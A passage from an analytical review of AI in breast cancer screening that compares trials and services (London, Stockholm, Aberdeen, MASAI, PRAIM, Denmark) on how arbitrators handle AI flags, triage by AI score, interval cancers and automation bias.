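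The programme found 6.97 cancers per 1,000 examinations. Perfect arbitrators would have raised that to 7.30 by finding about 36 more cancers among the 20,120 disagreements. To have a 95% chance of finding more cancers than the programme did, arbitrators who recalled every screen-detected cancer would also have had to recall at least 63% of the interval cancers. If they recalled only 80% of the screen-detected cancers, they would have had to recall 91% of the interval cancers. They could also have recalled no more than about 6.5% of the women without cancer without raising the programme's recall rate above its actual 3.38%.

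### 8,732 arbitrations by real readers

In *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening*, Warren, Venton and colleagues (2026) had people make the decisions. The researchers started with the mammograms of 50,000 women from two London screening centres, most of them screened in 2016. They analysed 45,602 after excluding the rest, mainly women whose images the AI could not process. They used the same version of Google's system that Kelly and colleagues tested.

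The researchers applied two versions of double reading to each woman's mammogram. In the human arm, they used the first and second readers' original verdicts. In the AI arm, they kept the first reader's verdict and replaced the second reader's with the AI's. They then applied each centre's own arbitration rule. One centre sends only disagreements to arbitration, and the other sends every case flagged by either reader. This produced 3,449 arbitrations in the human arm and 5,283 in the AI arm.

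Eighteen radiologists and four consultant radiographers from the two centres settled these cases in pairs. They worked at their usual workstations and looked first at the current images and any from the previous round. They then saw the original readers' opinions or, in the AI arm, the first reader's opinion and the AI's outlines, but no AI score. If they wanted to recall the woman, they drew a box around the suspicious area. Only one of the 22 had used AI before. Their training included a ten-minute video and 100 practice cases that showed the AI's result and the true outcome.

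Sensitivity after arbitration was 49.2% in the AI arm and 48.0% in the human arm. These figures are low because Warren and colleagues, like Kelly and colleagues, counted every cancer diagnosed within 39 months. Of the 723 women with cancer, 371 had an interval or next-round cancer, so the original screening's sensitivity was also 49% by this measure.

The difference of 1.2 percentage points could be due to chance, with a confidence interval from 0.7 points lower to 3.2 points higher. The study aimed to rule out a loss of 5 points, and this interval easily does so. Specificity was also similar, at 96.8% with AI and 96.5% with two human readers.

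The more interesting result is what happened between the flag and the final decision. The table converts the published percentages into numbers of women.

| Type of cancer | Women | Human arm: flagged | Human arm: recalled | AI arm: flagged | AI arm: recalled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Screen-detected | 352 | 352 | 326 | 349 | 325 |
| Interval | 136 | 21 | 8 | 44 | 12 |
| Next-round | 235 | 30 | 13 | 80 | 19 |
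| All | 723 | 403 | 347 | 473 | 356 |

Before arbitration, the AI arm had flagged 32.4% of the interval cancers and the human arm 15.4%. Afterwards the figures were 8.8% and 5.9%. The gap also narrowed for next-round cancers. The AI arm had 70 more cancers than the human arm before arbitration and nine more afterwards. Kelly and colleagues had found an 18–20% gain in detection with this software when they measured it before arbitration. With real arbitrators, the detection rate was 7.8 per 1,000 in the AI arm and 7.6 in the human arm, a difference that could be due to chance.

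The London pairs recalled 12 (27%) of the 44 interval cancers that reached them or had already been agreed for recall. In the Western Australian simulation, arbitrators needed to recall at least 63%. The comparison is rough because the two studies used different software and Australia screens more often than England, but the gap is too wide for those differences alone to explain.

The human arm also shows how much arbitration varies between panels. The programme had recalled all 352 women with screen-detected cancers. The study's pairs saw the same readers' opinions but dismissed 26 of these women, and they recalled 21 others whose cancers the programme had not diagnosed until later. Both numbers are larger than the difference of nine between the arms, so Warren and colleagues were right to have the pairs arbitrate both arms. If they had compared the AI arm with the historical decisions,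 it would have appeared to miss 27 screen-detected cancers because of AI, when nearly all of that difference came from changing the panels.

Each centre's arbitration rule also affected the result. At the centre that arbitrates only disagreements, the recall rate fell from 4.3% to 3.7% with AI. At the centre that arbitrates every flag, it barely changed (4.1% and 4.2%). One likely reason is that the first centre normally recalls a woman directly when both readers flag her. Services 1 and 2 in the study by Kelly and colleagues closely match these two centres. At the service resembling the first centre, second readers could see the first reader's verdict, and 3.2% of women went straight to further tests. The AI's result does not depend on that verdict, so it sometimes disagrees where a second reader would have agreed. Those women then go to arbitration, where a pair of readers can dismiss the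 finding. Much of the benefit at that centre may therefore come from arbitrating more cases. A programme could get some of it without AI by blinding its second readers or by arbitrating agreed recalls.

### The 93 cancers that arbitrators overruled

The AI flagged the mammograms of 93 women with cancer whom the pair of readers decided not to recall. Thirteen of these cancers were screen-detected, 28 were interval cancers and 52 were next-round cancers. *Improving breast cancer screening workflows with machine learning* (Xi and Golden, 2026), Google's own account of the research, describes these cases as correct AI decisions that panels mistakenly overruled. That is true only in the sense that the AI flagged a woman who had cancer or would later be diagnosed with it. Specialists who took no part in the arbitration had marked where each cancer was, or where it later appeared, and Warren and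 colleagues compared those locations with the AI's marks.

| What the AI had marked | Women |
|---|---|
| The cancer and nothing else | 24 |
| The cancer and other places too | 20 |
| One of the woman's cancers but not another | 4 |
| Only places where there was no cancer | 36 |
| Unknown, because the cancer's location was not on record | 9 |

In the 36 women with marks only in the wrong place, the arbitrators judged the marked findings correctly. Misplaced marks were common among all the early flags, as they were in Kelly and colleagues' study. The AI flagged 27% of the women with interval cancers but marked the right place in only 16%. For next-round cancers, the figures were 29% and 15%.

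Warren and colleagues suggest that false marks contributed to the dismissals in other cases. The overruled cancers had an average of 1.27 false marks, compared with 0.52 for all women with cancer and 0.12 for women without it. Their explanation is plausible for the 20 women whose cancer was one of several marked places. But the average also includes the 36 women whose marks were all false, so it would be high even if false marks had no effect on the arbitrators.

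Earlier images, which the arbitrators use and Google's system does not, probably mattered more. Of the 93 women, 75% had an earlier mammogram, compared with about half of all arbitrated cases in the AI arm. The readers reported that the earlier images changed their decision in 65.7% or 71% of the overruled cases that had them (the article gives both figures). Dismissing an unchanged finding is sound practice on average, but it will sometimes miss a slow-growing cancer.

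A mark in the right place does not prove that a tumour was visible. For interval and next-round cancers, the specialists started from where the cancer eventually appeared and looked back at the earlier mammogram. Dismissing the 13 screen-detected cancers is harder to excuse, because the programme's own arbitrators or readers had recalled those women and the clinic had found the cancer. But the pairs dismissed twice as many screen-detected cancers in the human arm, so this is a weakness of arbitration in general.

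The arbitrators also handled a far larger number of false alarms. Of the 8,732 cases they judged, 8,148 were of women without cancer. The AI had flagged 3,124 of these, and the pairs of arbitrators correctly overruled it in 2,307 (74%). They spared about 25 healthy women a recall for each woman with cancer whose AI flag they wrongly dismissed.

If arbitrators had accepted all of those flags, they would have recalled about 2,400 more women, raising the recall rate in the AI arm from 3.9% to about 9%, close to American levels. One in 26 of these additional women had a current or future cancer, and one in 50 had a cancer that the AI had marked. Among the women actually recalled in the AI arm, one in five had cancer. Accepting every flag would clearly be a bad policy, but the evidence doesn't show whether arbitrators could have picked out a few dozen of the 93 cancers without recalling too many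 women who didn't have cancer.

### Who raised the flag in Stockholm

In the ScreenTrustCAD trial, two radiologists and an AI reader each judged every mammogram, so flags from people and flags from software can be compared directly. Dembrower and colleagues sorted the trial's consensus decisions by which readers had flagged the case. The last column of the table is calculated from their counts.

| Who flagged the mammogram | Flagged | Recalled | Cancers | Recalled women with cancer | Flagged women with a cancer found |
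|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 1,886 | 86 (4.6%) | 19 | 22% | 1.0% |
| One radiologist alone | 1,858 | 263 (14.2%) | 9 | 3.4% | 0.5% |
| Two radiologists, not the AI | 629 | 360 (57.2%) | 9 | 2.5% | 1.4% |
| AI and one radiologist | 632 | 244 (38.6%) | 61 | 25% | 9.7% |
| All three | 484 | 400 (82.6%) | 137 | 34% | 28% |

(The recalls in the table add up to 1,353, although the abstract gives a total of 1,348. The cancers add up to 235, compared with 269 in the main trial report. The later analysis covers 590 fewer women and 513 fewer flagged cases, so the women it leaves out were not a random sample.)

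The consensus meetings recalled women flagged by one radiologist three times as often as women flagged only by the AI. Yet among the women recalled, those flagged by the AI were six times as likely to have cancer as those flagged by a radiologist. Lunit, which makes the software, presented this as a "trust gap" between doctors and AI, according to TechNode Global's *Lunit Study in Radiology Highlights Trust Gap Between Radiologists and AI*.

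The contrast between 22% and 3.4% is weaker evidence for the AI than it looks, because a meeting that recalls only the most suspicious 5% of a group will find cancer in a larger share of those it recalls than one that recalls the most suspicious 14%, even if the groups are identical. Cancers per flagged case are a fairer measure, and by that measure the rate for AI flags is about twice the rate for flags from one radiologist (1.0% and 0.5%). Diagnostic Imaging's *AI-Initiated Recalls After Screening Mammography Demonstrate Higher PPV for Breast Cancer* reports that 13% of the women recalled after an AI flag alone had invasive cancer, compared with 3.07% after a flag from one radiologist. These are about 11 and eight women, or 0.6% and 0.4% of those flagged, which is a smaller difference than for all cancers.

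Before the arbitration meeting, two radiologists had judged the mammograms flagged only by the AI to be normal, whereas only one had done so for those flagged by a single radiologist. Careful arbitrators should give some weight to the extra normal reading, so part of the difference in recall rates is reasonable.

The recall rates are harder to justify for cases with two flags. Of the 629 women flagged by two radiologists but not the AI, the meetings recalled 57%, and nine cancers were found. Of the 632 flagged by the AI and one radiologist, they recalled 39%, and 61 cancers were found. The second group had a lower recall rate despite having nearly seven times as many detected cancers. The women who weren't recalled had no further tests, so the real difference in cancers could be even larger. In these cases, the meetings seem to have given a colleague's flag too much weight, the AI's too little,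 or both.

The arbitrators may also have paid too little attention when the AI rated a mammogram normal. Among women whose mammograms were flagged by one or both radiologists but not by the AI, 623 were recalled for further tests and 18 had cancer. This group accounted for 46% of all recalls in the table and 8% of the cancers. Stricter arbitration could have avoided many of the 605 false alarms, though it would probably have missed some of the 18 cancers. Questioning flags raised only by radiologists may help as much as getting radiologists to trust the AI's flags more often, which has been the main focus of discussion of the trial.

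### Distrust or sound filtering

The researchers offer both explanations. AuntMinnie's *Do radiologists trust mammography AI software?* quotes them as saying that the results suggest "a differential reliance on decision support", depending on whether it came from the AI or a fellow radiologist. They also acknowledge that the mammograms flagged by AI might contain signs that are "less obvious for a radiologist", which could explain the results without any mistrust of the AI.

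Arbitrators have reservations about AI. In Warren and colleagues' survey, 15 of 21 readers said they "somewhat trusted" it, the second-lowest of five options, and only one chose anything above "moderately". Twelve thought it flagged calcifications too often, and twelve considered it unreliable for women with earlier images. The second complaint correctly describes how the software works.

Aberdeen's screening service provides a record of why arbitrators dismiss AI flags in real patients' cases. *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening* (de Vries, Lip and colleagues, 2026) describes how the service used Mia, the product also used in Hungary, in 2023. When routine double reading ended without a recall but Mia flagged the mammogram, two or three senior readers reviewed the case with the AI's outlines in front of them. They were instructed to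 recall women with subtle changes as well as those with plainly suspicious ones.

The arbitrators reviewed 1,345 cases flagged by AI, recalled 55 women and found 11 cancers, seven of them invasive. Of the women they did not recall, 54% were not recalled because nothing had notably changed since the earlier mammogram. In another 30% the marked area looked benign, and in 7% the AI had marked calcium in a blood vessel. Most of the remaining cases involved old surgical scars, areas where there was nothing to see, or areas where earlier tests had ruled out cancer.

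The panel settled 63% of the cases within 30 seconds. It recalled seven of those 848 women, and three of the seven had cancer. Of the cases that took between one and two minutes, it recalled 17%. de Vries and colleagues see this as a sign that senior readers can override the AI quickly and competently. The times alone don't show whether the readers judged the cases competently or dismissed the AI's flags out of habit, but the panel gave reasons that a radiologist would also accept for dismissing a colleague's flag.

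Four services have now reported what happened when people reviewed flags that the AI had added to normal double reading.

| Service | AI flags reviewed | Share recalled | Recalled women with cancer | Cancers per 100 flags |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stockholm | 1,886 | 4.6% | 22% | 1.0 |
| Aberdeen | 1,345 | 4.1% | 20% | 0.8 |
| Hungary, routine use | 1,186 | 4.0% | 23% | 0.9 |
| Germany | 861 | 17% | 7% | 1.2 |

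The first three are very similar, although they used two different AI products and their reviewers worked under different rules. In Aberdeen and Hungary, the flags include some cases that a human reader had also flagged and arbitration had dismissed. The German conference described by Lehnen and colleagues was about four times as likely to recall a flagged case. If reviewers elsewhere were dismissing many visible cancers, the German approach should have found far more of them. It found 1.2 per 100 flags, which is only slightly more and could easily be chance with ten cancers.

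The comparison suggests that most dismissals of AI flags are sound, but it is not conclusive because the software, the operating points and the underlying rate of cancer all differed. The recall rates are also relevant to the Western Australian simulation. In the first three services, reviewers recalled under 4% of the flagged women in whom they found no cancer, well below the limit of 6.5%. Arbitrators can evidently be strict enough to keep recalls down, but they have not shown that they can do so and still identify most of the interval cancers.

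Distrust of the AI could still be leading arbitrators to miss some cancers, most likely among the Stockholm cases flagged by the AI and one radiologist. The best evidence will come from the women whom the meetings dismissed. In Stockholm, the meetings dismissed 1,800 women flagged by the AI alone. Among Norwegian women dismissed after discordant readings, one in 79 had cancer by the end of the next screening. At that rate, about 23 of the Stockholm women would have cancer. A much higher number would suggest that the meetings dismissed flags too readily. The follow-up planned in Stockholm should provide that number, while results from Aberdeen will require three years of follow-up.

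Researchers could separate the two explanations sooner by showing arbitrators the same marked mammograms and labelling each mark at random as the AI's or a colleague's. Any difference in recalls would be due to the label. The London study could not do this, because its readers always knew which marks came from the AI.

### Ways to make AI flags more useful

Developers could train the software to compare a mammogram with earlier ones, as human readers do. In Aberdeen, this might have removed up to half of the flags that the panel dismissed, and arbitrators would have more reason to take the remaining flags seriously. It would not necessarily help find the London cancers that readers dismissed because the finding had not changed, since software that learns to treat unchanged findings as harmless may stop flagging those cancers too.

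Reducing the number of flags is simpler, since a programme only has to choose a stricter operating point. De Vries and colleagues calculated that Aberdeen's next stricter setting would have cut reviews from 1,345 to 896 and recalls from 55 to 45, while still detecting ten of the 11 cancers. The Hungarian service's simulation gave a similar result. Fewer marks on each image would also help in cases like those of the 20 London women whose cancer was marked along with other places.

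Warren and colleagues suggest showing a confidence value and the type of finding, such as a mass or calcifications, for each mark. The idea is sensible, but the evidence for confidence values is not encouraging. Arbitrators at the Stockholm meetings could see the AI's scores, yet they were hardly more willing to recall women than the Aberdeen panel, which saw only outlines and a recommendation. Scores may be of little use until arbitrators learn how often a given value means cancer.

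Arbitrators could learn this from feedback on how their cases turned out, which Warren and colleagues also recommend. In routine screening, they can find out within weeks that an AI flag they accepted was a false alarm, but they may not find out for two or three years, if ever, that a flag they dismissed was a cancer. Arbitrators who learn only from experience may therefore come to trust the AI less than they should. Practice on old cases with known outcomes would avoid the delay, especially if the cases included cancers that earlier panels had dismissed.

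A more radical proposal is to recall women without arbitration when the AI gives a very high score. The cut-off would have to be extremely high. *High risk score of breast cancer by artificial intelligence (AI)* covers 129,385 Norwegian examinations, with 739 screen-detected and 208 interval cancers. The top 5% of scores would take in about 6,500 examinations, so even if they included every cancer, at least 85% of direct recalls would be false alarms. A high cut-off would also miss some of the cancers that people tend to dismiss. AuntMinnie shows two cancers from the Stockholm trial that only the AI had flagged, with scores of 73 and 54, the second barely above the trial's cut-off. The woman with a score of 73 had a 9 mm invasive tumour that had already spread to a lymph node.

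Arbitrators could also choose a middle course between recalling a woman and returning her to screening in three years. In London, about 80 of the 2,400 women (3.3%) whose AI flags the arbitrators overruled later had an interval or next-round cancer, compared with 0.8% of all the women in the study. So an AI flag indicated a higher risk even though most of the flags were false alarms and many of the marks were in the wrong place. Warren and colleagues mention earlier follow-up or additional imaging as possible uses of the flags. An extra mammogram after a year for each of these women would add about 5% to the number of examinations and give arbitrators a new image to compare with the old one.

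## Using an AI score to decide who gets a second reading

A programme can use AI to decide which mammograms need two readers, rather than to replace one reader on every mammogram. In this arrangement, known as triage, the software scores each mammogram before anyone reads it, and the score determines how many radiologists read it. The case for triage depends on how unevenly cancers are spread across the scores. If nearly all cancers score high, a second reading of a low-scoring mammogram rarely finds anything, and a programme short of radiologists can drop it.

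### The MASAI procedure

The main test of triage is MASAI (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence), a trial that randomised 105,934 women at four sites in southwest Sweden between April 2021 and December 2022. Three papers report on this one trial. *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*, by Lång, Josefsson and colleagues, describes the procedure and the results for the first 80,033 women. *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (2025) covers the cancers detected. In January 2026, Gommers and colleagues published the results on interval cancers.

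After a radiographer had taken the images, the image archive randomly assigned the examination to AI-supported reading or to ordinary double reading. In the AI group, the Transpara software scored each examination from 1 to 10. One radiologist read examinations that scored 1 to 9, and two read examinations that scored 10. The radiologists saw the score in their worklist before they opened the images. If the score was 8 or higher, the software could mark suspicious spots, but the radiologists first read the images without the marks and then with them. When an examination had a score of 10, the second reader could see the first reader's assessment, which is normal practice in that region.

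The worklist flagged the 1% of mammograms with the highest scores, and radiologists were told to recall these women unless the finding was an obvious false alarm. Radiologists still made every decision and could take difficult cases to a consensus meeting, but a high score alone never sent a case there. If both radiologists passed a mammogram with a score of 10, the woman got an all-clear. The case would have gone to discussion if the AI had replaced one of the radiologists.

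In the control group, two radiologists read every examination without AI. The same 16 radiologists read for both groups and rolled a die before each session to decide which group's mammograms to read. Only radiologists with more than two years' experience could read alone, which excluded one of the 16.

The table shows where the cancers were among the women in the AI group of the first analysis. It leaves out 306 women whose images the software could not score.

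| Score | Women | Radiologists | AI marks | Cancers found | Examinations per cancer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–7 | 30,464 (77%) | One | No | 6 | 5,077 |
| 8–9 | 6,351 (16%) | One | Yes | 30 | 212 |
| 10 | 2,875 (7%) | Two | Yes | 208 | 14 |

The 7% of women with a score of 10 had 85% of the detected cancers, and the 490 women flagged as the top 1% had more than half. Single reading is less clearly justified for women with a score of 8 or 9, because radiologists found cancer in 4.7 per 1,000 of them, close to the control group's average of 5.1. A programme with enough staff could give these women a second reading as well, which in MASAI would have added about 14% to the number of readings in the AI group.

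### Detection and workload

Over the whole trial, radiologists found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.0 without it. Ciurescu and colleagues report a detection ratio of 1.29 (confidence interval 1.09 to 1.51) and a 44.2% reduction in screen readings. Lång and colleagues did not time the readings. Assuming 50 examinations an hour, they estimate that the readings saved in the first analysis would have taken one radiologist 4.6 months.

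One concern in the MASAI trial was that radiologists reading alone would send more cases to consensus meetings, but the share did not change. The recall rate was 2.2% with AI and 2.0% without, and 1.5% of women in each group had a false alarm. In ScreenTrustCAD, by contrast, replacing a radiologist with AI increased the number of cases needing discussion by 21%.

For safety, the first analysis required only that the AI group's detection rate be above 3 per 1,000, although the researchers expected about 5 per 1,000 from ordinary double reading. That threshold was very low, so the later results matter much more.

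MASAI combined fewer readings with showing radiologists the AI's scores and marks, so its results can't separate the effects of the two changes. Removing a reader would not normally raise detection, so the scores and marks probably helped radiologists find the extra cancers. A programme that used the score only to cut second readings, and hid it from the radiologists, should not expect to find 29% more cancers.

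### Interval cancers in MASAI

During two years of follow-up, doctors diagnosed 82 interval cancers in the AI group and 93 in the control group, or 1.55 and 1.76 per 1,000 women. Gommers and colleagues report a ratio of 0.88, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.65 to 1.18. The trial was designed to rule out an increase of more than 20%, and the upper end of the confidence interval, an 18% increase, is just inside that limit.

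This makes AI-supported reading non-inferior, meaning not worse by more than the margin chosen in advance. The results are compatible with anything from six fewer to three more interval cancers per 10,000 women, so they do not establish that AI reduces them.

The headlines were less careful. Lund University announced 12% fewer interval cancers. That matches the two counts, but the difference of 11 cancers could easily be due to chance (p = 0.41). ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* stated as a finding that AI reduces cancer diagnoses "by 12% in the years following". An expert panel in *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* rightly calls the reduction nonsignificant.

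Sensitivity was 80.5% in the AI group and 73.8% in the control group, a difference that is harder to attribute to chance (p = 0.031). But most of the difference comes from the extra cancers found at screening. The published rates imply that radiologists detected about 338 cancers in the AI group and 262 in the control group. If the AI group had also had 93 interval cancers, as the control group did, its sensitivity would still have been 78%.

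Because the trial was randomised, both groups should have had about the same number of cancers at the start. Screening found 76 more cancers in the AI group, but that group had only 11 fewer in the following two years. Without AI, most of the other 65 would presumably have been found at the next screening or later, or not at all. Finding them sooner may help some of these women, but for others it is overdiagnosis. Lång and colleagues point out that a more sensitive method finds a backlog of cancers the first time a programme uses it, so the gain may shrink in later rounds.

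AuntMinnie's *AI-mammography finds more interval cancers, reduces workload* reports that sensitivity for in-situ cancers, such as DCIS, was no better with AI (90.7% versus 91.8%). Sensitivity was high in both groups because in-situ cancers seldom surface between screenings. The same figures imply that radiologists found more in-situ cancers with AI, about 68 compared with 45 without it. If about 23 of the 76 extra cancers were in situ, roughly 53 were invasive, which makes overdiagnosis less likely to explain the whole increase.

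The interval cancers in the AI group also looked less dangerous. Fewer were invasive (75 versus 89), larger than 2 cm (38 versus 48) or of the faster-growing types (43 versus 59). Gommers and colleagues present these comparisons as descriptive. All three differences are in the same direction, but the categories overlap heavily, since one tumour can count in all three.

### PRAIM in Germany

The German PRAIM study was much larger than MASAI, but it was not randomised and it kept both readers. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) reports on 461,818 women at 12 screening sites from July 2021 to February 2023. Some of the researchers work for Vara, which makes the software.

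Vara's system tags nearly 60% of examinations as normal in the radiologist's worklist. It also prepares an alert, called a safety net, for the most suspicious 1.5%, but shows it only after the radiologist has read the examination and called it normal. The software then outlines the suspicious area, and the radiologist keeps or changes the verdict.

With AI, radiologists found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.7 without it, an increase of 17.6% (confidence interval 5.7% to 30.8%). The recall rate was about the same, at 3.7% with AI and 3.8% without. More than half of the extra cancers were DCIS, which rose from 0.8 to 1.4 per 1,000. Invasive cancers rose from 4.8 to 5.2 per 1,000, but that difference could be due to chance.

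These results depend on a large statistical correction. Radiologists chose for each examination whether to use the AI software, and some used it to read the examinations it tagged as normal, then switched to their old software for the rest. The control group therefore had more than its share of suspicious mammograms. Before the correction, detection was 6.4 per 1,000 with AI and 6.0 without, and recalls were 4.5% and 3.8%. The correction more than doubled the gain in detection and turned a higher recall rate with AI into a slightly lower one. Eisemann and colleagues tested their method on a dummy intervention and found almost no effect, as expected, but MASAI remains the stronger evidence.

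The safety net yielded about nine cancers for every 100 alerts, compared with about one per 100 AI flags in Stockholm, Aberdeen and Hungary. Radiologists saw 2,233 alerts, changed their verdict after 1,077 of them, and eventually recalled 541 women, of whom 204 had cancer. The yield was probably higher mainly because the operating point was much stricter, with fewer than 1% of examinations leading to an alert on screen. Eisemann and colleagues write that radiologists would have missed all 204 cancers without the safety net, but the other radiologist may have flagged some of them. Nobody yet knows how many cancers were among the 1,156 alerts that radiologists rejected.

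### Routine use in Denmark

The Capital Region of Denmark, which includes Copenhagen, has used AI scores to triage mammograms in routine screening since 18 November 2021. Vejborg (2026), who heads the programme, describes the arrangement in *Experience with introduction of AI in Breast Cancer Screening*. When a mammogram has a low score, the AI counts as the first reader and one radiologist as the second. Two radiologists read the others independently, with help from the AI. According to the University of Copenhagen's *AI successfully helps detecting more breast cancers around Danish capital*, disagreements between the AI and a radiologist go to a consensus discussion, as do those between two radiologists.

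Before introducing the system, Vejborg and colleagues used 114,421 older examinations to simulate a rule that let the AI decide some cases alone. The AI cleared women with scores below 5 and recalled those with the very highest scores, and the simulation used the radiologists' original double reading for everyone else. Sensitivity was 69.7%, compared with 70.8% for radiologists, and there were a quarter fewer false alarms. When the AI alone assessed every mammogram, it matched the radiologists' sensitivity but raised 5,825 false alarms, compared with their 2,107. When the programme introduced the AI, it still had a radiologist read every mammogram.

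The screening programme began with single reading for scores up to 5 and raised the limit to 7 in May 2022, according to *Early indicators of the impact of using AI in mammography screening*. By the end of that year, 67% of 79,270 examinations had qualified for single reading. The number of readings fell by 33.5% in the first 11 months, less than in MASAI, which used single reading for scores up to 9.

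Detection rose from 70 to 82 per 10,000 women, and about half of that increase was DCIS. Vejborg's breakdown by screening interval suggests that women in the AI period had generally waited longer since their previous mammogram, which gives cancers more time to appear. But detection also rose from 64 to 96 per 10,000 among women screened 2.33 to 2.66 years after their previous mammogram, so the longer wait probably doesn't explain the whole increase.

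The recall rate fell from 3.09% just before AI was introduced to 2.46% afterwards. This fall is less impressive than it looks, because the rate had been 2.5% one round earlier, so the 3.09% seems to have been unusually high. In February 2026, Vejborg listed data on interval cancers as the next step.

### Letting the AI decide when it is confident

A score near the middle of the scale can mean that the finding is mildly suspicious or that the software's estimate is uncertain. Verboom, Kroes and colleagues tried to separate these by having the AI estimate both the probability of cancer and how certain that estimate was. When the estimate was certain enough, the AI cleared women whose probability was below a threshold and recalled those above it. Two radiologists read all the other mammograms.

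One of their measures of uncertainty was entropy, which is highest when a probability is 50% and falls towards zero as it approaches 0% or 100%. For a probability *p*, it is:

−*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂ (1 − *p*)

A probability of 50% gives 1 bit, and a probability of 1% gives about 0.08.

AuntMinnie's *Hybrid AI reading shows success in breast cancer screening* describes a test of the rule on 41,469 Dutch examinations from 2003 to 2018. According to *AI-guided hybrid reading maintains mammography accuracy*, the AI was too uncertain to decide in 61.9% of them, so radiologists would have read those and skipped the other 38%. Detection and recall stayed close to those of ordinary double reading. Healthcare in Europe shows the only screen-detected cancer, in a 52-year-old woman, that the AI would have missed under the entropy rule.

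The data are weak on interval cancers, which surface after screening. They include 332 screen-detected cancers but only 34 interval cancers, about 9% of the total, compared with 23% in the Norwegian cohort. Many interval cancers may be missing from the records. One of the researchers told the Radiological Society of North America that sending women home without a radiologist seeing their mammogram was a future possibility, but "we're not there yet".

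Allegretto, in *Mammography AI approach finds more breast cancers, reduces workload*, describes a prospective study of this approach, published in March 2026, in which no radiologist read the low-risk mammograms, about two-thirds of the total. Cancer detection rose by 15%, and recalls by almost as much. The gain in detection does not show how many cancers were in the unread two-thirds, since those can be found only as interval cancers or at a later screening.

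### When the AI gives a cancer a low score

The rules differ most in who still has a chance to find a cancer when the AI or a radiologist has overlooked it.

| Rule | The AI scores a cancer low | The AI scores a cancer high, but a radiologist passes it |
|---|---|---|
| AI replaces one reader | One radiologist can flag it for arbitration | The AI's flag sends it to arbitration |
| MASAI | One radiologist can flag it, knowing the score is low | A second radiologist reads it if the score is 10 |
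| Denmark | One radiologist can flag it for consensus | A second radiologist reads it |
| PRAIM | Two radiologists can flag it, though a "normal" tag may influence them | An alert asks the radiologist to reconsider |
| Dutch hybrid, AI confident | Nobody looks | The AI recalls the woman without a radiologist |

In ordinary double reading, two people read every mammogram, so each cancer has two chances of being found, whatever it looks like. Triage by AI score gives a second reading only to high-scoring mammograms, where most of the cancers are.

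*Retrospective evaluation of a CE-marked AI system, including 1,017,208 mammography screening examinations* reports that the 70% of Norwegian examinations with the lowest AI scores contained 107 of 5,977 screen-detected cancers (1.8%) and 625 of 1,812 interval cancers (34.5%). The programme would have missed about one screen-detected cancer per 10,000 women screened if nobody had read these examinations, and fewer if one reader had.

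Two radiologists also miss most of the cancers that the AI scores low. Dropping the second reader for low-scoring mammograms therefore misses few additional cancers, but it also does little to find the ones that both readers miss. Better software may not change this soon. In *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model*, the version of Transpara used in MASAI gave a score of 10 to 87.1% of screen-detected cancers and 45.0% of interval cancers. A newer version gave a 10 to 93.5% of screen-detected cancers but only 44.5% of interval cancers.

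Radiologists can plainly see a few of the cancers that AI scores low. In 12 of the 107 Norwegian cases, both radiologists had given the breast a score of 3 or more. A programme that lets AI clear women without a radiologist reading their mammograms would have to explain such misses to patients.

Some cancers may receive low scores because the software has no earlier images for comparison. In Denmark, the single readers found 14 cancers among 53,438 low-scoring examinations, or one in 3,817, and all 14 were new or had changed since the previous mammogram. Transpara had no earlier images to compare. Vara's software uses them when they are available, and in PRAIM the radiologists found only one cancer per 7,745 examinations tagged as normal. The cut-offs and reading arrangements also differed, so the comparison is only suggestive.

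Among 260,739 women, radiologists following PRAIM's rule caught 20 cancers in examinations that the AI had tagged as normal. Eisemann and colleagues calculated that if nobody had read the tagged examinations, detection would still have been 16.7% higher than without AI and recalls 15% lower, but those 20 women would have been given the all-clear.

### Automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's suggestion even when it is wrong. A radiologist who follows a false mark may recall a woman needlessly. A radiologist who trusts a falsely low score may miss a cancer, and under MASAI's rule no second reader would check that mammogram. Second readers in England showed a similar tendency to follow a colleague's decision to recall.

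Lång and colleagues tried to use this bias. They expected radiologists to raise fewer false alarms when they knew a score was low, and to miss fewer cancers when they knew it was high. This is reasonable if the score is accurate, since the chance of finding cancer was about one in 5,000 at scores of 1 to 7 and one in 14 at a score of 10. A radiologist who demanded equally strong evidence in both groups would ignore useful information.

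MASAI provides partial evidence on automation bias. The same radiologists read with and without AI, and false alarms were equally common, so the marks and scores did not cause more needless recalls overall, though there could still have been more among women with high scores and fewer among those with low ones. The trial has not yet shown whether low scores made radiologists miss cancers, because the researchers had not run the software on the control group. Lång told AuntMinnie that they are now doing so, which will let them compare women with equally low scores whose radiologists did or did not know the score. To separate the effect of the score from the loss of the second reader, they would also need to look at the control group's first readers alone.

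In PRAIM, radiologists found 1.3 cancers per 10,000 examinations tagged as normal in the AI group and 2.3 in the control group. Automation bias could explain this difference, but so could radiologists moving suspicious cases to their old software, and the counts are only 20 and 25 cancers. Radiologists also spent a median of 16 seconds on examinations tagged as normal and 30 seconds on untagged ones, but normal mammograms are quicker to read anyway, so this alone is not evidence of carelessness.

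When radiologists see the AI's mark first, the programme also loses their independent readings. Agreement between two radiologists who started from the same mark is weaker evidence than agreement between two who each found the spot unaided. Without independent readings, the programme has no record of what each radiologist would have seen without help, which makes it harder to tell whether the radiologists or the software are getting worse.

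Delaying when radiologists see the AI's output can reduce this loss. ScreenTrustCAD hid the AI's results until the consensus meeting, PRAIM held back the alert until the radiologist had given a verdict, and MASAI showed the marks only after a first look. But the MASAI scores and PRAIM's "normal" tags were visible from the start. Under triage, hiding the score would not fully prevent the loss, because a radiologist working through the single-reading list already knows that the AI gave those mammograms low scores.

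The bias may also grow. Lång and colleagues warn that good results could lead radiologists to rely on AI too much, and PRAIM covers a period when its radiologists were still learning to use the software. Results from the first year or two may therefore understate the bias.

One proposed remedy is to tell the radiologist how reliable each AI result is. Hall (2026) reports in *Can an Emerging AI Framework Reduce Potential Automation Bias* that one such system had 93% sensitivity and that 94.6% of its negative results were correct. In ordinary screening, calling every mammogram normal would be correct more than 99% of the time, so the test cases must have included far more cancers than usual. Neither figure measures whether radiologists who see this information are better at rejecting the AI's wrong suggestions.

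## Counting the work saved

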